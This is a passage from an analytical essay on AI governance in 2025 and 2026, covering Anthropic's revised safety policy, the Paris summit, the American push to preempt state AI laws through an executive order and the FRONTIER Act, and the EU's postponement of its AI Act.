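Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons, so it had only weak evidence to persuade others to act. One company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also described an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments had moved toward competitiveness and growth. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals continued, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.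 The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has the same logic.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote that their first reaction was negative but that they became more favorable after studying the details. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. Williams and Freund concluded that being honest about a constraint is better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

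That seems right about honesty, but it is bad news for anyone relying on clause IV. A promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring framework of the 12, decided that it could not make one alone. It did explain itself publicly, as a company that changes its approach is supposed to do under the Seoul text. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by July 8. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but it leaves outsiders unsure which promise to hold the company to.

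### Substitutes for law, or first drafts of it

Voluntary promises may have given governments and companies a way to avoid binding rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress had passed no such law. Washington instead obtained another set of voluntary promises in September 2026. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can give the impression of significant action even when the company changes nothing.

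The other interpretation is that the promises were rough drafts of later laws, and the texts of those laws support it. California's SB 53 requires a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk. This is close to Seoul's clause II, but it carries a penalty. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice also require frameworks. Legislators also fixed some of the gaps. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model, so the argument over Google's timing could not arise in the same form.

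The drafting theory fits transparency well but clause IV much less well. California's legislators made companies publish their thresholds but did not ban releasing a model that crosses one. Europe's code goes further. Developers that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they still set the limits themselves. The promise that would have burdened companies the most has therefore had the least influence on American law.

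Turning a company's promises into law can also discourage it from making good ones. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic now keeps a legal compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. This may let it keep the voluntary policy ambitious, but it also means that the law does not necessarily cover everything the company promises in that policy.

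The promises count against the excessive regulation argument. Twelve companies wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law that requires one can hardly ruin a large developer. Opponents can reply that a law is unnecessary if companies do the work anyway, but that reply became weaker after the audits found eight signatories without a proper framework and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The American laws would address only some of these problems. Several of the eight are probably too small, or train models too small, for the state thresholds to cover them, and a covered developer can still rewrite its framework to promise less.

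## February 2025: the Paris summit and the American change of course

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Donald Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Trump's order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that obstructed the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan. The order was titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", but Trump identified no particular barrier in it and gave no estimate of what any barrier had cost. The word "safe" appears only in the name of Biden's order, which Trump had revoked.

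For developers, the new order changed little at first, because the revocation had already ended Biden's reporting duty.

### Vance's case against regulation

JD Vance, the new vice president, explained the policy to other governments on February 11. In a speech of about 15 minutes, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he announced that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He used all five versions of the argument, though only a loose form of the patchwork one:

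| Version | Vance's claim | Support he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | The GDPR means endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines | No figures, but he said some firms block European users to avoid it |
| Small firms | The GDPR hurts smaller firms, and restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents | None beyond the GDPR |
| Patchwork | Foreign governments may tighten rules on American companies | Unspecified reports |
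| Race with rivals | The United States leads because it kept regulation light | A forecast that over half of some $700 billion in AI spending in 2028 will go to the United States |
| Acting too early | Rules would stop the industry just as it takes off | Comparisons with the steam engine and Bessemer steel |

Vance's claim about small firms and the GDPR is his best supported, because the studies of venture capital back it, although he cited none of them. But laws on frontier models exempt nearly all small firms. His other European example, the Digital Services Act, concerns online content, and he objected to it mainly as censorship. He never mentioned the EU AI Act or any other law written for AI, so he gave no example of an AI safety rule that harmed innovation.

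Vance's only number, the $700 billion forecast, may be right about where the money will go. But it doesn't show that light regulation is the reason, since American start-ups also have access to far more venture capital than European ones. And some of the "unparalleled" investment that Vance praised happened while Biden's reporting duty was in force, so the duty can't have deterred investors much.

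Vance also argued that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market. He suggested that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. The question is reasonable, since OpenAI had advocated licensing in 2023, and an established company can get a license more easily than a newcomer. But OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047, which exempted most newcomers. At the summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Large companies can benefit from rules or from their absence, so their lobbying is a poor guide to whether a particular rule is worthwhile.

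Vance said very little about safety. Near the end he said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. He also compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's saber, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. These remarks cover misuse by enemies, but not an accident or loss of control over a model at a well-meaning American company.

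Vance did want AI systems to be free from "ideological bias". If a government enforced this, someone would have to define bias and test for it, which would also impose costs on developers that Vance didn't count.

### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories of the joint text. At Bletchley, governments had acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, but the Paris text doesn't mention misuse or loss of control. Those governments had been most worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Of these, the Paris text includes only disinformation, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Most of the text is about access to AI in poorer countries, energy use, jobs and market concentration.

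The statement mentions safety mostly in a list of qualities that AI should have, along with openness and inclusiveness. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but neither asked the companies to do more nor checked whether they had kept their promises. CSIS observed that many of the companies had met the Seoul deadline, but that they used the event to show new products and none presented its framework.

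Neither text created a duty for AI developers, so the Paris governments retreated only from talking about severe risks. They took fairly practical steps on other subjects. They launched an incubator for public-interest AI, agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and welcomed an observatory on its energy use.

Part of the difference came from who attended. The British had capped their summit at 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS thought this made agreement much harder. But France also wanted a different kind of event. The organizers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* described a "shift from science fiction to reality". President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to advertise France's nuclear electricity to companies building data centers, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.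 According to the Dayton Daily News article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), the organizers hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry dominated by the United States and China.

Macron did not go as far as Vance. He favored cutting red tape, but argued that people would reject AI they considered unreliable, so some regulation would help it spread. Hallam (2025) reported both positions in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also promised less bureaucracy. She spoke immediately after Vance, who left without hearing her.

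### Why Washington and London did not sign

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cited reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The excessive regulation argument can't fully explain the refusal, since signing would have cost American companies nothing. China, which Vance had criticized without naming it, signed the statement.

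Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. The government agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A note on the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI. Earlier summits, including Britain's own at Bletchley, had the same limit, so the exclusion of military AI can't have been the whole problem. But the Paris text also left out criminals who use AI to build weapons, a subject the Bletchley text had discussed, and this gives the British complaint some substance.

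Not everyone believed the explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with the United States. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and PYMNTS quoted a British source who blamed particular wording that Britain had been unable to change.

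In a letter that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the government's account almost word for word and added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI while keeping the burden on business low.

### A "missed opportunity" for whom?

Many people in the AI industry liked the change of tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Paris summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, and his colleagues told Axios that government leaders were privately more interested in attracting data centers than in safety. The R Street Institute praised Vance for defending "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should be free to launch products without asking officials first.

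The critics disagreed about what the summit had missed. Bengio thought that leaders had ignored scientific evidence of major risks. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from existential threats but considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement because it found the text too vague. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the United Nations and elsewhere.

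Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called Paris a missed opportunity. He accepted much of Vance's premise, since his first demand was that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries. But he concluded that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help to measure dangers such as cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. His position shows that someone can take the race seriously and still support safety rules. Vance had told governments to distrust such requests from large companies, but a duty to publish a safety plan would do little to protect Anthropic from start-ups if it applied only to frontier developers.

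### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

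Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change". This was broadly true of its work on frontier risks. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. He also cited Bengio's report as a reason to take seriously the possibility that "the models themselves" could be dangerous without a malicious user. The main loss was the work on bias. Kyle said his department was addressing bias through other programs, but a critic quoted by UKAuthority worried that the narrower remit would leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

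The American institute came closer to disappearing. Axios (2025) reported that nobody from it had been invited to Paris, and that the administration soon targeted it in mass firings of recent hires, who made up most of its staff. It narrowly avoided major cuts. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan that would have kept "safety" in the name. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

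The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But neither the old institute nor the new center has ever had the power to limit anyone.

The center would still test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not list loss of control, which Kyle had kept on the British agenda. He also added two tasks, examining rivals' AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The second task fits poorly with testing, because a foreign regulator might reasonably hesitate to trust the center's finding that an American model is safe if the center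 is also arguing against that regulator's rules.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk toward speed and competition. MacKenzie seems more accurate about the testing, and Carvao about its purpose. In May 2026 a related consortium that advises on AI standards also dropped "safety" from its name. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now focus on innovation and adoption, and that the change was meant to help carry out Trump's action plan.

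### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. In the copy by Chiang, the section on innovation begins with the heading "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and the notes cite Vance's Paris speech. But the plan treats some safety problems more seriously than the speech did. Insurance Journal (2025) highlighted the plan's statement that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood".

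In response, the White House proposed a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how to interpret what happens inside AI models, control them and make them withstand attacks. The government would also write guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, and fund test sites for AI in areas such as health care and transport. Researchers at the think tank IAPS welcomed plans to respond to AI incidents and monitor foreign frontier projects. LawAI, which works on AI law, also supported the focus on testing and noted that the science is still at an early stage.

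These measures fit the excessive regulation argument well, because taxpayers would bear the cost and developers would have no new duties. They also help make up for companies' underinvestment in safety research. But the plan would not require companies to use the results. The law firm Steptoe pointed to a possible exception, a suggestion that regulators should "over time" explore using such tests when they apply existing law. That could eventually give a test legal consequences, though the plan set no date.

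The plan's admission that frontier systems are poorly understood is also hard to reconcile with its push for faster adoption, including in the military. By Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning, this poor understanding is a reason to adopt the systems gradually. The proposed testbeds could serve as the early experiments the two economists allow for, but the plan did not make wider adoption wait for the results.

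Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that supported much of the plan's safety research, criticized some of its other proposals. One was a requirement that federal agencies buy only "objective" language models, which put Vance's demand about bias into procurement policy. The group also objected to limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI rules. The White House was trying to use these limits to discourage state AI laws, three weeks after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on them.

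## 2025 and 2026: the attempt to override state AI laws in the United States

In May 2025, House Republicans added to President Trump's main budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters used the patchwork version of the excessive regulation argument, that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules at once. But Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state ones, so the moratorium would have removed the rules as well as the differences between them.

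### How the moratorium failed

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions have to affect federal spending or revenue. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, described how this rule changed the proposal. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas first introduced a version that mentioned the federal broadband program (BEAD) only in passing. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied enforcement more closely to the program's money. The think tank argued that the new text still banned state and local AI rules outright, and that states could lose their share of the program's full $42.5 billion, not only of the $500 million the bill added.

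On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition. Cruz had negotiated a five-year compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, and when she abandoned it, he voted for removal too.

In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a new moratorium on state AI laws, either in the annual defense bill or by executive order (S&P Global, 2025). Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

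### What the order told officials to do

The order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose BEAD money not needed for building networks.
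- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state could keep its law on the books if it agreed not to enforce it while receiving the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the bill, so the task force could still sue over a state's child safety law.

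### Why an executive order cannot erase a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and rules agencies make under powers Congress gave them. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials, so Trump could tell the attorney general to sue Colorado but could not tell a Colorado court to ignore Colorado's law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

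Each of the order's methods therefore needs another legal basis. The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig welfare even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The task force can also argue that a state law conflicts with a federal one, but Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. A claim that forced disclosure violates free speech may have a better chance, because it rests on the Constitution itself.

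The funding condition has a similar problem. Congress decides what states must do to receive federal money, and courts expect the conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. Trump seems to have anticipated this, since he told the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI rules could undermine broadband projects. But the connection is weak for a law like SB 53, because a frontier developer's safety plan has little to do with building broadband networks. Hung (2026) also discusses two doctrines that favor the states. The federal government cannot command state legislatures, and courts presume that Congress did not mean to override state law in areas states have traditionally governed.

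The FTC tried to show that state AI laws could conflict with an existing statute, the FTC Act, which forbids companies from deceiving customers. Its theory was that a state forces a company to deceive customers if it makes the company change a model's truthful answers to avoid discrimination. Trump wanted a policy statement on this by mid-March 2026. On July 1 the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft, under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

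A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. Even if they accepted the FTC's theory, it would hardly affect frontier safety laws, because a company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without changing what its model tells people.

On March 20 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", while Matt Schruers of CCIA praised its urgency. Like the order, the framework could not override any state law unless Congress acted.

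Some supporters wanted quicker relief. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) set out a coalition's January request that Congress temporarily preempt certain state AI laws while it worked on a lasting framework. A time limit partly answers the objection that preemption would leave a permanent gap in regulation. But companies that disliked regulation would have little reason to press Congress for a permanent law during the pause.

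### What the states did

In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the bill he had vetoed in 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after Trump's order.

California requires safety plans and incident reports, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York set up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, a $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of revenue and a $3 million fine 0.6 percent, so the fines may deter less than the publicity would.

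Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad AI law that covers more than frontier models. CCIA opposed it at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. The warning is more persuasive here than against New York's law, because broad AI laws can cover many kinds of products and give states more room to differ.

The White House had more success in Utah, where it sent a letter instead of suing. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. It would also have required child protection plans for chatbots with at least a million monthly users, if minors were likely to use them. In the letter, sent to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill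 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

The patchwork argument doesn't explain the White House's opposition to HB 286 well. The bill used the same computation threshold, revenue threshold and 15-day reporting deadline as California's SB 53. A developer that already complied with SB 53 would have had to add the child protection plan and prepare for lawsuits by whistleblowers, but the White House could have asked Fiefia to remove those parts. It called the bill unfixable instead, which suggests that it objected to state frontier rules even when they matched each other.

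### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the only state law that Trump named in the order. It required companies that develop or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess the systems' effects. Trump wrote that the law might "even force AI models to produce false results". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it.

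On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado to replace its law, but state officials already had doubts about it. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and in August 2025, months before Trump's order, the legislature postponed it to June 2026. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the federal government's legal theories. Seven weeks later, the FTC proposed its statement about laws like the one Colorado had replaced.

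### What does SB 53 cost developers?

Neither Trump's order nor CCIA's estimate of the cost of state laws gives a figure for SB 53. A commentary on the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* complains that two opponents of state regulation "don't even bother to estimate" its costs, but the commentary itself calls those costs "relatively modest" without measuring them.

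Rinehart's chatbot estimates for an early draft of the RAISE Act offer a rough comparison. The highest was 2,810 hours in the first year. At an assumed $300 an hour, that would be $843,000, or about 0.17 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The extra cost of SB 53 may be lower for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had already published safety frameworks when Newsom signed it. They would still have to pay for legal review and new reports, and they could be fined.

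The law also does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A company might still delay a release to finish its report, but finding out how often this happens would require internal records of planned and actual release dates.

### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra taxes and save it $39 billion on contracts by 2035.

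The tax figure is based on a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $659 billion that year. Wagener assumed that this gain would phase in from 2026 and that the government would collect 17.3 percent of it, the usual share of GDP that goes to federal revenue.

Wagener wrongly credited preemption with the entire effect of AI that Penn Wharton had forecast. His table compares "GDP With Federal Preemption" with a baseline that includes none of the gain from AI. That comparison would be correct only if state laws would otherwise eliminate the whole gain for ten years. Wagener himself claims only that adoption would probably "slow significantly". If state laws removed a tenth of the gain, preemption would add about $56 billion in tax revenue.

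Lee, Larsen, Webb and Cuéllar found a 16 percent fall in managers' planned AI use. If state laws instead cut the gain by that percentage, the figure would be about $90 billion. Even this estimate favors preemption, because some of those managers had read about a general AI law, and a federal standard could reduce their planned use in the same way.

The contract savings depend on a different calculation:

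| Step | Wagener's assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on professional services | $1.3 trillion over ten years | Extends one year's spending of $126 billion |
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 15% | Comes from CCIA's own research |
| Extra adoption because of preemption | 20% | He gives no source |
| Overall productivity gain | 15% × 20% = 3% | Works only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI |
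| Savings for the government | 3% of $1.3 trillion = $39 billion | Assumes that contractors pass on the whole gain |

The fourth step can easily double the result. If half of the workers already used AI, a 20 percent increase would add only 10 workers in every 100. The productivity gain would then be 1.5 percent and the savings $19.5 billion.

In another version of the estimate, Wagener put the total at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracts and up to $204 billion from taxes. That is less than half the total in the other version, even though the contract savings are higher. Neither version subtracts the value of any harm that state laws might prevent.

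CCIA's count of 131 enacted state laws used data last updated on July 10, 2025, so it does not include SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Texas, North Dakota and Utah account for 32 of the 131 and California for three, while ten states enacted none. That makes Trump's "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" an exaggeration. Wagener predicted that states would keep passing two or three laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", but he did not identify any two laws that conflict.

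### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The moratorium had offered nothing in return for overriding state laws, but this draft offered federal safety requirements. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to LawAI, its reporting duties resembled those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it added a system of independent audits.

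In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would block a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data and part of another on labeling AI-made content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft had no such category.

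Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, also supported the draft. The labor federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to the preemption. Some House Democrats who lead on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

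Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to attack state laws in court. They had reason to worry, because development and use are hard to separate. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, it would be regulating use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply and could argue that the state was regulating development. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reported.

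### The FRONTIER Act

The draft covered so many subjects that it might have gone to eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven bills passed the Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published puts developers into three tiers:

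| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report by the time of each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan |
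| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed verifier judge at least every six months whether its safeguards are good enough |

The spending test fixes a weakness in the state laws. A well-funded laboratory could spend billions on a powerful model before it had many customers, and the states' $500 million revenue test would exempt it from their heavier duties. The federal test would cover the laboratory once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

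The verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is close to the calculation in Jones's model, where small changes in the assumptions reversed the answer. An optimistic forecast of medical breakthroughs could therefore justify a lot of risk, unless the Commerce Department's rules specified how to weigh such forecasts.

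The preemption in the FRONTIER Act is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering third-party audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases.

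Attorneys general in states that opted in could also sue developers under the federal law. This would preserve some local enforcement, but a state that found a new danger could not add a duty to address it. The bill would also leave a gap in incident reporting, because it would require reports only on models above 10^26 operations, while its ban on state reporting rules, as written, covers developers of any AI model. A state might therefore be unable to require reports about a small model designed for biology. Newsom had warned about small, specialized models when he vetoed SB 1047.

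### The move to a floor

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would change the bill to floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

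If the federal law set only a minimum, any state could still go further, so supporters of a single national rulebook would lose some of the uniformity they want. The loss might be small in the short run, because California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the bill's 72 hours, and no state requires a verifier to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A developer that met the federal standard would already meet most state requirements. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one state requires faster reports and another requires more detailed ones. If the bill left that to courts, companies could face years of uncertainty.

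At a panel on December 1, Schruers said that preemption was "not really an objective" for its own sake and that the industry wanted a consistent national approach. Butler said that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal rules. These positions partly overlap, since a strong enough federal law would give states less reason to add their own. Schruers and Butler still disagree about whether a state should be able to go further when Congress is slow to act.

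The National Governors Association took a position between the two. On November 22 it asked Congress for a national framework that leaves states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. It accepted that Washington should oversee national and international risks. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would fit that division fairly well, because catastrophic risks cross state lines, but the 2025 moratorium would not, because it also covered everyday uses of AI.

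By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor a federal frontier law. Obernolte had hoped for a December vote on a package combining the bills. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrat Frank Pallone is then likely to lead the committee responsible for it, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). At the December panel, Schruers expected some progress in Congress, but Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year. Fiefia was also doubtful and plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah.

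## 2025 and 2026: Europe postpones rules while Britain and Asia choose lighter ones

The main duties on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them until at least December 2027.

### How delay became EU policy

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on EU competitiveness in September 2024 at the European Commission's request. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He supported the aims of the AI Act and the GDPR but warned that overlaps and inconsistencies between them could hold back European AI companies. He also blamed expensive energy, scarce venture capital and a fragmented single market, and postponing AI rules does little to fix those problems.

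A year later Draghi asked the Commission to pause the high-risk rules until people better understood their drawbacks. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the Act, cited his report to support the view that the accumulation of rules had sometimes harmed competitiveness. That view was about EU law in general and could not rest on experience with the high-risk duties, because no company had yet had to follow them.

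*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) collects several industry warnings about the EU's AI rules. France Digitale, a start-up association, feared the financial burden on young companies, the industry group CCIA predicted less investment in European AI, and executives warned in open letters that businesses might leave the EU. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules.

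The American government was also pressing for changes. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and in November Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to looser digital regulation. It is hard to tell how much this pressure influenced the AI Act. The threats mostly concerned EU laws on online platforms and competition. The Commission also left unchanged the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers and would probably have been among the first removed if Washington had dictated the changes.

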